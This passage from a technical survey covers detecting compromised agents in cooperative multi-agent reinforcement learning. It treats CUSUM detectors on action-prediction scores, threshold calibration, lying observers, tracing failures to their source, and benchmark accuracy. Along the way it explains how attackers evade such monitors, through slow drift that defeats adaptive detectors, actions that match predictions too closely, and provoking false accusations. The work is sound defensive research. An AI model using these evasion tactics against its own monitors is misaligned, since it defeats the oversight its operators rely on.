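| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.58 | −1.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.42 | −0.52 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A normal teammate in the second situation scores lower than a random victim in the third. When the prediction is uniform, the score is zero whatever the teammate does. Kazari and colleagues observed this in Tag, where the first few moves are almost unpredictable and scores stay near zero with or without an attack. In StarCraft, the agents have more than ten actions and the predictor gives some of them very low probabilities, so an attack that picks one of those stands out.

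Albrecht and Ramamoorthy handle the changing distribution by simulation. At each step, their algorithm also scores actions drawn from the predicted distributions. These scores are used to estimate the distribution of the test statistic if the hypothesis is true. In their experiments, 50 simulated sequences were enough. However, the test uses the whole history, so like any overall average, it is slow to detect a late change.

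A simpler correction is to subtract the expected score at each step, which the observer can compute exactly from the prediction. If the predictions are right, the corrected score averages zero in every state, and a CUSUM can accumulate it.

The bets described earlier offer another correction, which also comes with a false-alarm guarantee. With K possible actions, let the observer multiply its stake by (1/K)/p(a). The logarithm of this multiplier is

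log( (1/K) / p(a) ) = −z − log(K × max p),

so it is the negative of the normality score minus a term that depends on the state. It is also the log-likelihood ratio for a victim that acts at random. With the second prediction in the table, a scores −1.03 and every other action +0.92. With a uniform prediction, every action scores zero, as it should when an action carries no evidence. The guarantee holds as long as the predicted probabilities are correct. The 2023 detector uses neither correction.

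### Predicting a continuous action

One way to handle continuous actions is to divide each dimension into intervals and treat every combination of intervals as a discrete action. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With three intervals per dimension, the five-dimensional actions in Tag give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the nine-dimensional actions of the leading agent in World Comm give 19,683.

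The 2025 detector instead predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Its mean μ is the expected action, and its covariance matrix Σ describes the spread and the correlations between action dimensions. For d dimensions, the network has d outputs for the mean and d(d + 1)/2 for the covariance, a total of 20 in Tag and 54 for the World Comm leader.

The network outputs the entries on and below the diagonal of a matrix L, whose other entries are zero, and the detector computes the covariance matrix from the Cholesky factorisation Σ = LLᵀ. Any such L with a positive diagonal gives a valid covariance matrix. If the network output the entries of Σ directly, the result could easily be invalid, for example by giving some combination of dimensions a negative variance.

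The factor also simplifies the calculations. Let y = L⁻¹(a − μ), the deviation of the action from the prediction, rescaled so that its components are uncorrelated with variance 1. Maximising the average log-density of the recorded actions is then the same as minimising the average of

2 Σ log lₖ + yᵀy,

where the sum runs over the diagonal entries lₖ of L. The first term penalises wide predictions and the second penalises misses. There is no need to invert L. For example, if the rows of L are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the action deviates from the mean by (2, −1), then the first row gives y₁ = 2/2 = 1 and the second gives y₂ = (−1 − 1 × y₁)/1 = −2.

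The quantity yᵀy is the squared Mahalanobis distance, written D² below. It measures how far the action is from the mean in units of the predicted spread. In the example, D² is 1² + 2² = 5. A deviation of (2, 1) is just as large in each dimension, but its D² would be only 1 because this teammate's two action dimensions normally rise and fall together. A diagonal covariance matrix omits this correlation and would give both deviations a squared distance of 1.5.

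### A score with a constant mean

The Gaussian density is highest at its mean, so the normality score of a continuous action is the log-density at a minus the log-density at μ. The terms with det Σ cancel, which leaves

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) = −D²/2.

Kazari and colleagues prove that if the teammate's action follows the predicted Gaussian, z has mean −d/2 and variance d/2, where d is the number of action dimensions. To find the mean, they write D² as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ⁻¹(a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ. The expected value of (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ is Σ, so the expected value of D² is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. This product is the d × d identity matrix, so its trace is d.

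If the Gaussian is correct, the components of y are independent standard normal variables, so D², the sum of their squares, has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The variance of this distribution is 2d, so −D²/2 has a variance of 2d/4 = d/2.

The mean and variance of the normal score don't depend on μ or Σ, so they are the same whether the observer is nearly certain of the next action or knows little about it. This isn't true of discrete scores, or of scores based on the Beta and Dirichlet distributions, which Kazari and colleagues also tried. For the Beta and Dirichlet scores, they went back to the windowed average.

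Control engineers had already used D² to detect false sensor readings. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) predict a physical plant's sensor readings with a Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy measurements. They then run a CUSUM on D², which they prefer to a log-likelihood ratio because an attacker can produce almost any sequence of readings, so the distribution under attack is unknown.

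### Accumulating evidence in both directions

The detector first standardises the score:

u(t) = (z(t) + d/2) / √(d/2),

which has mean 0 and variance 1 in normal play. It then keeps two running sums, each with an allowance κ:

C⁻(t) = max(0, C⁻(t−1) − u(t) − κ),

C⁺(t) = max(0, C⁺(t−1) + u(t) − κ).

The detector raises the alarm when either of two sums crosses its threshold. The lower sum, C⁻, grows when scores are too low, meaning the actions are further from the prediction than usual. The upper sum, C⁺, grows when the actions are closer to the prediction than usual.

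Suppose a teammate has four action dimensions, and the detector uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10 for both sides. The normal score then has mean −2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. In the sequence below, the attack starts at step 5 and raises the squared distance to 16. Each corrupted action has a score of −8 and adds (8 − 2)/1.41 − 0.5 ≈ 3.74 to the lower side, which crosses the threshold at the third corrupted action.

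| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance D² | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Score z | −1.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −2 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Lower side C⁻ | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 3.74 | 7.49 | 11.23 |
| Upper side C⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper side treats a teammate as suspicious when its actions match the observer's predictions too closely. Normal actions vary around the prediction, partly because the policy is random and partly because the teammate reacts to things the observer cannot see. A victim that always takes the predicted action has stopped reacting to its own observations. An adversary could use this behaviour to avoid triggering a one-sided detector.

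The upper side is slower, because a score cannot exceed zero. With four dimensions, even a perfect match adds only 2/1.41 − 0.5 ≈ 0.91 per step, so reaching a threshold of 10 takes at least 11 steps. With an allowance above √(d/2), the upper side could never rise. Kazari and colleagues allow a separate threshold for each side, so the upper side's can be lower. Six perfect matches would cross a threshold of 5, which still keeps the upper side's false alarms more than 7,000 steps apart on average if the Gaussian is exact.

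### What the allowance stands for

Without an attack model, the two sums may look like rules of thumb, but each is the exact CUSUM for a particular attack. Suppose that under attack the victim's actions keep the predicted mean while their covariance is c times the predicted one. The log-likelihood ratio is then

(1 − 1/c) × D²/2 − (d/2) log c.

This log-likelihood ratio is linear in D², as are the increments of the two sums. With four dimensions and an allowance of 0.5, the lower side matches it, up to a constant factor, for c ≈ 1.9, and the upper side for c ≈ 0.44. Against attacks with these values of c, the sums have the same optimality as CUSUM, provided that the Gaussian is correct and the scores are independent. The lower side also detects attacks that move the average action, since a shift of m predicted standard deviations raises the expected D² from d to d + m².

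A common rule sets the allowance to half the shift in the mean that the detector should catch, measured in standard deviations. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020), a paper on statistical process control, warns that this rule can be suboptimal when data are far from normally distributed. That applies here because D² is skewed. An attack with c = 1.9 shifts the mean score by about 1.27 standard deviations, so the rule gives an allowance of 0.63 instead of 0.5.

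An allowance that is too small is worse than one that is merely suboptimal. Murguia and Ruths point out that if the constant subtracted at each step doesn't exceed the normal average, the sum grows until it crosses any threshold. The allowance therefore also determines how much error in the predicted spread the detector can tolerate. The lower side tends to rise in normal play once the true average of D² is more than 1 + κ√(2/d) times the predicted one. Kazari and colleagues used allowances of 0.5 in Multiwalker, 0.75 in Tag and 0.05 in Pistonball, which leave margins of about 35, 47 and 7 percent.

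### What a matching average leaves open

To check the Gaussian assumption, Kazari and colleagues compared the average normal score in each game with the theoretical value.

| Game | Theoretical mean, −d/2 | Average score in normal play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | −2 | −2.010 |
| Tag | −2.5 | −2.490 |
| World Comm | −4.5 | −4.441 |
| Pistonball | −0.5 | −0.508 |

They take the close agreement as support for the Gaussian approximation, but it is weaker support than it seems, because the training objective pushes the average towards −d/2 whatever the true distribution is. Multiplying all the network's covariance matrices by c would change the objective to d log c + E[D²]/c plus a constant, which is lowest at c = E[D²]/d. Such rescaling can't improve a fully trained network, so the minimum must be at c = 1 and the average of D² on the training data must be d. The proof of the mean also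 uses only the covariance, not the Gaussian shape.

The average score can match the theory even when actions are far from Gaussian. Suppose a one-dimensional action is always either −1 or +1, with equal probability. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so D² is 1 at every step and the average score is exactly −0.5, as the theory predicts. The score's variance, however, is 0 instead of the predicted 0.5. The table does show that the predicted spread of actions has about the right scale, which matters in Pistonball, where the allowance is small.

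False alarms also depend on the shape of the scores' distribution, especially its tail. If D² is chi-squared, a random-walk calculation with four dimensions, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10 gives a mean time to false alarm of about 7,300 steps for the lower side and more than 50 million for the upper side, which accumulates the distribution's short tail. If the standardised scores were normally distributed with the same mean and variance, the mean time for the lower side would be about 141,000 steps. Thresholds from standard CUSUM tables for normal data would therefore give far more false alarms than planned, even with a perfect predictor.

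Simulations in the process-control literature show similar effects. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) applied a rank-based CUSUM to data that became heavily skewed but kept the same mean and variance. The mean time to an alarm fell from 500 steps to between 82 and 101. Skewness can also make alarms rarer than intended, as happened with a conventional CUSUM on right-skewed data in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009).

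Dependence between steps matters at least as much. If the Gaussian prediction were exactly right given everything so far, including the teammate's earlier actions, y would be standard normal whatever had happened before, and the scores would be independent. But the 2025 predictor's input is the observer's history, which contains the teammate's earlier actions only as far as the observer's observations reveal them. If something hidden from the observer, such as an obstacle, keeps the teammate off its usual path for several steps, the same cause can produce several large prediction errors. In the extreme case where every score is repeated for five steps, the average score is still −2, but the lower side's mean time to false alarm drops from about 7,300 steps to fewer than 200.

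The recordings of normal play allow better checks. A designer can compare the variance of the scores with d/2, compare their most extreme values with the chi-squared distribution, and measure the correlation between successive scores. If successive scores are correlated, *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* recommends resampling blocks of consecutive values when designing the CUSUM, so that the simulated data keep the dependence.

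### Several peaks and uninformative observations

The Gaussian assumption is exact when the teammate's policy is Gaussian with a mean that depends linearly on the teammate's observation, and that observation is Gaussian given what the observer sees. The covariance of the predicted action then has two parts, one from the randomness of the policy and one from the observer's uncertainty about the teammate's observation. The policies in Tag and World Comm come from a variant of DDPG, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, so in those games almost all of the predicted spread should come from the observer's uncertainty.

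A Gaussian can be a poor model of the observer's uncertainty. In the earlier example with food hidden from the observer, suppose the teammate moves by about −1 or +1 to reach it. The true distribution has two peaks, but the Gaussian has one peak at 0, an action the uncorrupted teammate never takes. A victim that stays at 0 and collects nothing therefore gets the highest possible score. The upper side of the CUSUM would detect this after 16 steps with Pistonball's allowance and a threshold of 10. If the predictor had two narrow peaks instead, the detector would catch it at the first step.

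Wenger and colleagues use a more flexible predictor, a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that transforms a simple distribution through a series of reversible steps into a complicated one that can have several peaks. This would solve the problem of the idle victim, but the average log-density of a normal action would no longer be constant, because it depends on how uncertain the prediction is in each situation. Since flows are easy to sample from, the observer could estimate this average at each step and subtract it, much as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy do with simulated actions.

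A victim that moves away from the hidden food can still leave no evidence, whichever predictor the observer uses. Kazari and colleagues similarly note that when a prediction is multimodal, with several peaks because the observer can infer little about what its teammate sees, distributed detection is bound to be difficult and a central detector with access to more observations may be necessary. The idle victim is an exception, since the observer can recognise its behaviour as abnormal without knowing where the food is.

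Even with a single peak, poor information weakens the detector because it widens the prediction, which makes every deviation look small. If the predicted standard deviations double, the squared distance in the worked example falls from 16 to 4, the average for normal play. Wenger and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared their network with an older one whose predictions were skewed or too spread out. The older network had trouble detecting a "sneaky" robot, which behaves normally until it nearly reaches its proper position and then moves towards its own target in small steps.

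An observer that only watches can't distinguish behaviours that differ only in situations that never come up. For this reason, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test often failed to reject a wrong hypothesis about agents that adapt to each other. Its accuracy improved when the observing agent acted at random, which created more varied situations. A predictor trained on normal play likewise has no data on how teammates act in situations that don't arise in normal play.

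### Teammates that keep learning

Everything so far assumes that policies are frozen. If a teammate keeps learning after deployment, its actions change for legitimate reasons, but the detector reacts as it would to an attack. In the four-dimensional example, an update that shifts the teammate's average action by two predicted standard deviations raises the expected D² from 4 to 8. The lower-side sum then grows by about 0.91 per step and crosses a threshold of 10 after about 11 steps. Smaller updates can go undetected, but the sum tends to rise after any shift above about 1.2 standard deviations.

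The scores cannot distinguish an update from a takeover, since both can produce the same actions in the same situations. The observer needs other information, such as a trusted announcement of the update. It could then record new normal episodes, retrain the predictor and restart both sums at zero. Kazari and colleagues used 20,000 episodes of 25 steps for Tag, so recording that many again would take half a million steps, before any retraining. Until the predictor is retrained, the team has no reliable detector, and if an adversary takes over an agent during the recording, the adversary's behaviour will be recorded as normal.

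Another option is to adjust the model of normal behaviour gradually during operation. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) does this with a detector that monitors agents' internal activations instead of their actions. After each round, the detector updates its model with data from the agents it has just classified as normal. Some of these may be compromised agents that it missed, so it keeps each update small to limit their effect on the model.

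Small updates protect against a sudden attack but not a gradual one. Suppose that at each step the observer sets its estimate of a teammate's usual action to 99 percent of the old estimate plus 1 percent of the latest action. If an adversary shifts the teammate's average action by 0.002 standard deviations per step, the estimate lags behind that average by only 0.2 standard deviations. This raises the expected D² from 4 to 4.04, so alarms are only slightly more frequent than in normal play. After 5,000 steps, however, the teammate's average action has moved by ten standard deviations. An observer that also kept the original predictor would detect a shift of that size within a step or two, but it would raise the same alarm if the teammate had legitimately learned to act that way.

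## Setting alarm thresholds and identifying the compromised agent

The designer has to choose the detector's threshold before any attack has happened, with only recordings of normal play to go on.

### Calibrating on attack-free episodes

The designer runs the detector, as it would run in deployment, on normal episodes that the predictor did not train on, because a predictor fits its training episodes better than new ones. For each episode, the designer records the highest value the sum reaches. If the designer can tolerate false alarms in 1 percent of normal episodes, the threshold is the value that 1 percent of these maxima exceed. This method requires no assumptions about the scores' distribution or how successive scores depend on each other, because the maxima come from real sequences of play.

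Setting an alarm threshold for a low false positive rate requires many attack-free episodes. Kazari and colleagues evaluated their continuous-action detector on 500. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, only five of those episodes exceed the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 2.3 percent. With 10,000 episodes, the range would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

Standard CUSUM tables are unsuitable for setting the alarm threshold because they assume independent, normally distributed data, and normality scores are neither. Kazari and colleagues consider the dependence between scores too complex for deriving an optimal stopping rule.

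In the earlier example with four action dimensions and an allowance of 0.5, the threshold for a γ of 15,000 steps would be about 7.8 if the scores were normally distributed, but because they are skewed, it must be about 11.1. The gap is wider for rarer false alarms, because each extra unit of threshold multiplies the mean time to a false alarm by 2.7 for normal data but only by about 1.95 for these scores.

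If every score also repeats for five steps, the threshold for the same γ is about 43. If an attack adds 3.74 to the sum at each step, the sum crosses 11.1 at the third corrupted action and 43 at the twelfth.

### From steps to episodes

Theorems limit false alarms through γ, while experiments usually report the share of normal episodes that contain a false alarm. A result cited by Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, connects the two. At high thresholds, the time until a CUSUM's false alarm has approximately an exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm at the next step hardly depends on how long the detector has been running. An episode of L steps then contains a false alarm with probability of about

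1 − exp(−L/γ),

which is close to L/γ when γ is much larger than L.

For a false positive rate of 1 percent per episode, γ must be about 15,000 with episodes of 150 steps and about 2,500 with episodes of 25 steps. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the episode length. The formula slightly overestimates the rate for a detector that restarts in every episode, because the detector's sum begins at zero and cannot reach a high threshold in the first few steps. The formula can also fail if the scores behave differently at different stages of the game.

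### Ninety detectors

In the larger StarCraft task that Kazari and colleagues used in 2023, ten agents play episodes of 150 steps. If each agent runs a CUSUM detector on every other agent, the team runs 10 × 9 = 90 detectors, and each of them can raise a false alarm.

If the alarms of 90 detectors are independent, the first alarm comes on average 90 times as early as any particular detector's. To keep the whole team at a γ of 15,000, each detector therefore needs a γ of about 1.3 million. For a CUSUM on log-likelihood ratios, this raises the threshold log γ from 9.6 to 14.1, and the first-order delay rises in proportion, by nearly half. In the four-action example, the delay rises from about 8 to 12 steps for the blatant attack and from about 60 to 87 for the stealthy one.

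This adjustment is safe even if the alarms are dependent, because the probability that at least one detector raises a false alarm is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. But it may be much too cautious. If the nine observers of an agent always raised their false alarms together, the team would in effect have ten detectors, and a threshold of 11.9 would be enough.

To account for this overlap, the designer can set one threshold for all 90 sums. The designer records the highest value that any of the sums reaches in each normal episode, then uses the value that 1 percent of episodes exceed. Sums with different scales need rescaling first. This method also needs less data than setting each detector's threshold separately. Each detector could then be allowed a false alarm in only one episode in 9,000, and the designer would need tens of thousands of episodes to estimate its threshold.

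Using fewer detectors also keeps the threshold lower. In Pistonball, Kazari and colleagues let each piston watch only the pistons next to it, so ten pistons need 18 detectors and the log threshold rises by 2.9 instead of 4.5. But the piston at each end of the row then has only one observer.

Published false positive rates may not cover the whole team. In both the 2023 and the 2025 experiments, one agent is the victim and the others watch it. The curves come from varying the thresholds for that victim, which suggests that the rate counts only the detectors monitoring it. If each agent in a team of ten had a false positive rate of 1 percent, and false alarms about different agents were independent, the rate for the team would be about 10 percent.

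### One accuser or several

In their experiments, Kazari and colleagues treat an agent as compromised as soon as any non-victim's detector raises an alarm. They also suggest requiring alarms from more than one observer, but did not test this.

If false alarms were independent, requiring a quorum would be very effective. If the ten-agent team acted only when two observers accused the same agent within one episode, each detector could have a γ of about 28,000 instead of 1.3 million, which would lower the log threshold from 14.1 to 10.2. The team would have to wait for the second-fastest observer, but each observer would raise its alarm sooner.

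The independence assumption is doubtful here because all nine observers judge the same actions. If a teammate steps around an obstacle that none of them can see, several will probably flag the move at the same moment, and a second flag will add little evidence. A quorum helps most when the observers' errors have different causes, for example because they stand in different places.

An attack may also be visible to only one teammate. The any-observer rule would catch it, but a quorum of two would miss it, no matter how low the threshold for the second observer's false alarms.

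### Observers that lie

The any-observer rule has another weakness if the adversary also controls what the victim reports. The victim observes nine healthy teammates and can raise a false alarm about any of them. The experiments exclude this possibility by counting only alarms from non-victims, but a real team does not know which agent's alarms to ignore.

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in which sensors report to a central monitor and an adversary controls some of the sensors. If all sensors are honest and independent, the best procedure is one CUSUM on the sum of their log-likelihood ratios. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) shows that one compromised sensor is enough to defeat this procedure. The sensor constantly reports a strong signal, so the sum climbs steadily whether or not a change has happened. To keep the mean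 time to false alarm at γ, the threshold has to grow in proportion to γ instead of log γ, and so does the delay. The paper's bounds imply that the delay is more than a third of γ, or more than 5,000 steps when γ is 15,000.

Bayraktar and Lai run a separate CUSUM for each sensor and wait for the second alarm, since one liar can supply only one of the two. The liar raises the false-alarm rate most by sounding its alarm immediately, because a false alarm from any of the N − 1 honest sensors is then enough to reach two. It delays detection most by staying silent, because two honest sensors must then detect the change. Bayraktar and Lai prove that, whatever the liar does, the delay still grows only logarithmically with the mean time to false alarm. If there may be several liars, the monitor waits for one more alarm than the largest possible number of liars, which must be less than half the number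 of sensors.

Fellouris and colleagues compare this rule with two others and allow for honest sensors that the change does not affect, which correspond to honest observers in a team who cannot see that anything is wrong. Let K be the number of observers, M the largest possible number of liars and B the number of honest observers who can see the attack. The last column of the table applies their first-order delays to the stealthy attack, with γ = 15,000, K = 9, M = 1 and B = 5.

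| Rule | Alarm condition | Possible values of L | Worst-case delay | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-th alarm | L observers have each crossed the threshold at some time | M + 1 to B | log γ / D | 60 steps |
| Voting | L scores are above the threshold at the same time | M + 1 to B | log γ / ((L − M)D) | 60 steps for L = 2, 15 for L = 5 |
| Low-Sum-CUSUM | The sum of the L lowest scores crosses the threshold | K + 1 − B to K − M | log γ / ((B − M)D) for L = K − M | 15 steps for L = 8 |

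Low-Sum-CUSUM leaves out the M highest scores when L = K − M, so a liar that reports a huge score cannot cause an alarm by itself. A liar that reports zero replaces one honest score in the sum, but the other scores can still push the sum over the threshold. Voting can be equally fast, but only if the team knows B in advance and sets L = B. If L is larger than B, the team has to wait for a false alarm from an agent that cannot see the attack.

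In simulations with one compromised sensor and five honest ones, Low-Sum-CUSUM was the fastest and the rule that waits for the second alarm was the slowest. With two compromised sensors and three honest ones, the order reversed. Fellouris and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when honest sensors outnumber compromised ones by exactly one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no rule has a shorter first-order delay than Low-Sum-CUSUM when M sensors may be compromised.

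A team of agents is unlikely to achieve the fourfold gain in the last column, because that gain comes from pooling independent observations and the teammates all watch the same actions. Nine observers with identical views and predictors would provide no more evidence than one.

The limits on L, however, follow from counting and do not require independence. If m compromised agents accuse the same teammate, a quorum must have at least m + 1 members, or they could get a healthy agent identified as compromised without any other votes. If they do not accuse each other, identifying one of them requires at least m + 1 honest agents that can observe its misbehaviour. The team therefore needs at least 2m + 1 agents, even if every agent can observe all the others. In Pistonball, if only neighbours can observe each other, no quorum could identify a compromised piston at the end of the row, because it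 has only one neighbour.

### When a healthy teammate looks worse than the victim

Even honest observers may flag the wrong agent, because an attack can also make healthy teammates act abnormally. A healthy agent that reacts strongly may cross its alarm threshold before the compromised agent does.

Kazari and colleagues point out that the detector scores each agent separately, so it should still work with several victims. In a test with two victims, accuracy stayed high. The test counted an attack as detected when the team had flagged both victims, but it did not measure how often the team also flagged a healthy third agent. Their false positive rate does not cover this either, because it comes from episodes without any attack.

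A simple precaution is to compare when the agents' scores started to rise instead of when they crossed the threshold. The last step at which an agent's CUSUM was zero is an estimate of when the change began. For example, a misled teammate's score might leave zero at step 12 and cross the threshold at step 18, while the victim's score has been rising slowly since step 5. The teammate would be flagged first, even though the victim's score started to rise seven steps earlier. This comparison is only a hint, because scores also leave zero for a while in normal play.

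### Tracing a failure to its source

In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use a two-stage method to look for the first agent to fail, which they call "Patient-0". The method uses the agents' neural networks and observations instead of their visible actions, so it needs much more access than an observer has.

The first stage looks for agents whose policies have become fragile, meaning that a tiny change in what the agent observes would greatly change how strongly its policy favours an action. For agent i with observation o, let

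J(o) = −log πᵢ(a* | o),

where a* is the action that the policy currently prefers. The method adds a small disturbance η to the observation and computes how far J departs from a straight-line prediction:

J(o + η) − J(o) − ∇J(o)ᵀη ≈ ½ ηᵀHη,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J. Suppose the policy has two actions and picks the preferred one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is a number in the observation. The second derivative is then p(1 − p), which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.24 at p = 0.6. The same disturbance leaves a remainder 24 times as large when the agent is nearly undecided. The method learns the normal range of this remainder from fault-free episodes and flags an agent when it goes far beyond that range. The first agent flagged is the provisional source.

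This stage can easily miss an agent whose actions an adversary replaces. The remainder depends only on the agent's policy and observations, so a replaced action affects it only after changing what the agent observes. By then, the action may also have changed what the agent's teammates observe.

The second stage therefore works backwards from the flagged agent. It uses that agent's critic, a network that estimates the agent's future reward from the state and everyone's actions. Let g and H now be the first and second derivatives of the negative of agent i's estimated reward with respect to agent j's action. The sign of

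Dᵢⱼ = gᵀHg

shows whether a deviation by j in its most harmful direction does increasing or decreasing extra damage to i as it grows. For each possible source j, the method considers a short period before the alarm and adds up how far j's own remainder was from normal, counting only steps with positive Dᵢⱼ and giving recent steps more weight. It moves to the agent with the largest total and repeats the search from there. It stops when no remaining influence is large enough or when the trail would return to an agent it has already visited.

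In one five-agent episode, the attack hit agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first stage flagged agent 1 at step 7. Agent 3's remainder had hardly risen. The second stage found that three teammates strongly influenced agent 1 and correctly traced the failure to agent 3.

Shefin and colleagues tested the method in Simple Spread, where agents cooperate to cover a set of landmarks, and in a three-against-three StarCraft battle. They used teams trained with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. The attack forced an agent to take its worst action. From 500 original episodes for each Simple Spread team and 100 for each StarCraft team, they made variants for every ordered pair of agents and two types of attack timing. This produced 6,000 variants for each three-agent Simple Spread team, 20,000 for each five-agent team, and 1,200 for each StarCraft team.

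| Task | Algorithm | Source correct after stage 1 | Downstream-first errors corrected | Source correct after stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
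| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The first stage is right in at least 84 percent of cases, so in these tasks the agent that fails first is usually the source. The second stage helps most where the first is weakest, but sometimes by less than its correction rate suggests. For the MADDPG team in StarCraft, correcting 70.8 percent of all first-stage errors would have raised accuracy from 84 to 95 percent, but accuracy rose only to 88 percent. Either the correction rate doesn't cover many of the errors, or the second stage also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

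To check whether the influence measure identifies dangerous moments, a separate test forced the same bad action at a step where the measure was high with positive curvature, and at a step where it was low without positive curvature. In Simple Spread, the first intervention made the affected agent unstable for longer in 71 to 82 percent of comparisons. In StarCraft, the figures were 54.5 percent for MADDPG and 59.7 percent for HATRPO, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. The evidence that the method traces real influence is therefore much weaker in StarCraft, even though it often identifies the right source there.

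The method assumes that each failure has a single source, so it does not cover two agents attacked at once. It also needs a critic that is differentiable in every agent's action. HATRPO does not train such a critic, so the researchers fitted one afterwards from recorded play. Shefin and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to thresholds and time windows and that the derivatives take extra computation. They report no false-alarm rate and leave online detection in larger teams to future work. For now, the method is better suited to investigating an alarm than to raising one. A team under attack would also need trustworthy copies of each agent's policy and observations, since a compromised agent could falsify its own.

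### After the alarm

Kazari and colleagues did not test any response to an alarm, whether evicting the suspect, replacing it or adjusting the other agents' policies.

Evicting an agent is reasonable only if the alarm is likely enough to be true, which depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an adversary attacks one episode in 1,000, and the team detects 95 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Out of 100,000 episodes, 95 would have a true alarm and about 1,000 would have a false one, so about 9 percent of alarms would be real. Evicting the suspect after every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevents more than ten times the harm caused by losing a healthy agent.

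The harm from evicting a healthy agent depends on the task. A large swarm may perform almost as well after losing one drone. In the stricter foraging games, the team gets food only if every agent acts on it together, so evicting one healthy agent reduces the reward to zero. An adversary in these games can therefore defeat the team just by provoking a false accusation.

Evicting an agent may also cause further false alarms, because the predictors learned from games with a full team and the remaining agents may behave differently without the missing one. To prepare for this, the designer would have to record normal play with each agent missing in turn. Kazari and colleagues trained their predictors on 20,000 episodes, so recording that many for each missing agent in a team of ten would take 200,000 episodes. StarCraft recordings already cover part of this, because units also die in normal play.

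A team can reduce the harm from mistakes by using two thresholds. Crossing the lower one triggers a response that is easy to undo, such as switching the other agents to policies that rely less on the suspect, and crossing the higher one triggers eviction. In the ten-agent example, making false evictions a hundred times rarer than false alarms raises the log threshold from 14.1 to 18.7. The team then evicts the blatant attacker after about 16 steps instead of 12, and the stealthy one after about 116 instead of 87. At the same attack rate of one episode in 1,000, about 90 percent of evictions will be justified if the team still catches 95 percent of attacks before the episode ends.

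## Measured accuracy and delay in benchmark tasks

No theorem establishes how well these detectors work in a real game, so the evidence comes from simulation. Kazari and colleagues let trained teams play with and without an attack and recorded when the observers raised an alarm. Most of the attackers in their experiments know nothing about the detector and don't try to look normal. They either do as much damage as they can or act at random.

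The main measure is the AUC. For a detector with a single threshold, the AUC is the probability that the score peaks higher in a randomly chosen attacked episode than in a randomly chosen normal one. An alarm at any step of an attacked episode, even the last, counts as a detection.

### Near-perfect scores with discrete actions

In 2023, Kazari and colleagues tested their discrete-action detector in Tag, foraging and two StarCraft battles, with 400 episodes per attack. In the action attack, developed by Guo and colleagues, a policy trained to minimise the team's reward controls the victim. The observation attack, developed by Lin and colleagues, misleads the victim through what it sees.

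| Attack | StarCraft, 5 units | StarCraft, 10 units | Tag | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Observation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

The lowest figure is for the observation attack in foraging. Kazari and colleagues don't report how much that attack reduced the team's reward. The victim may have misbehaved in ways that were hard to detect, or the distorted observations may have misled it less often.

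### Three attacks on continuous actions

The 2025 experiments cover the four games for which Kazari and colleagues built the Gaussian detector. Only an agent's immediate neighbours monitor it in Multiwalker and Pistonball, while all its teammates do in the other two games.

| Game | Team size | Action dimensions | Steps per episode | Team reward without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | 5 | 4 | 200 | −12.7 |
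| Tag | 3 | 5 | 25 | 101.8 |
| World Comm | 4 | 9 for the leader, 5 for the others | 25 | 37.6 |
| Pistonball | 10 | 1 | 125 | 228.6 |

The negative reward in Multiwalker suggests that even the unattacked team sometimes drops its package, which brings a large penalty.

The reward-minimising attack is the continuous version of the action attack. The adversary trained for 20,000 episodes against the frozen team, and the researchers kept its most harmful policy. The random attack picks each action uniformly from the whole allowed range. The gradient attack starts from the action a that the victim would have taken and shifts every dimension by a fixed amount ε in the harmful direction:

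a′ = a − ε × sign(∇ₐQ(a)),

where Q is the victim's own estimate of future reward. If a′ lies outside the allowed range, the attack moves it back to the edge. A larger ε would normally do more damage and be easier to notice, but Kazari and colleagues don't give the value they used. Their results for the gradient attack therefore describe one unspecified strength.

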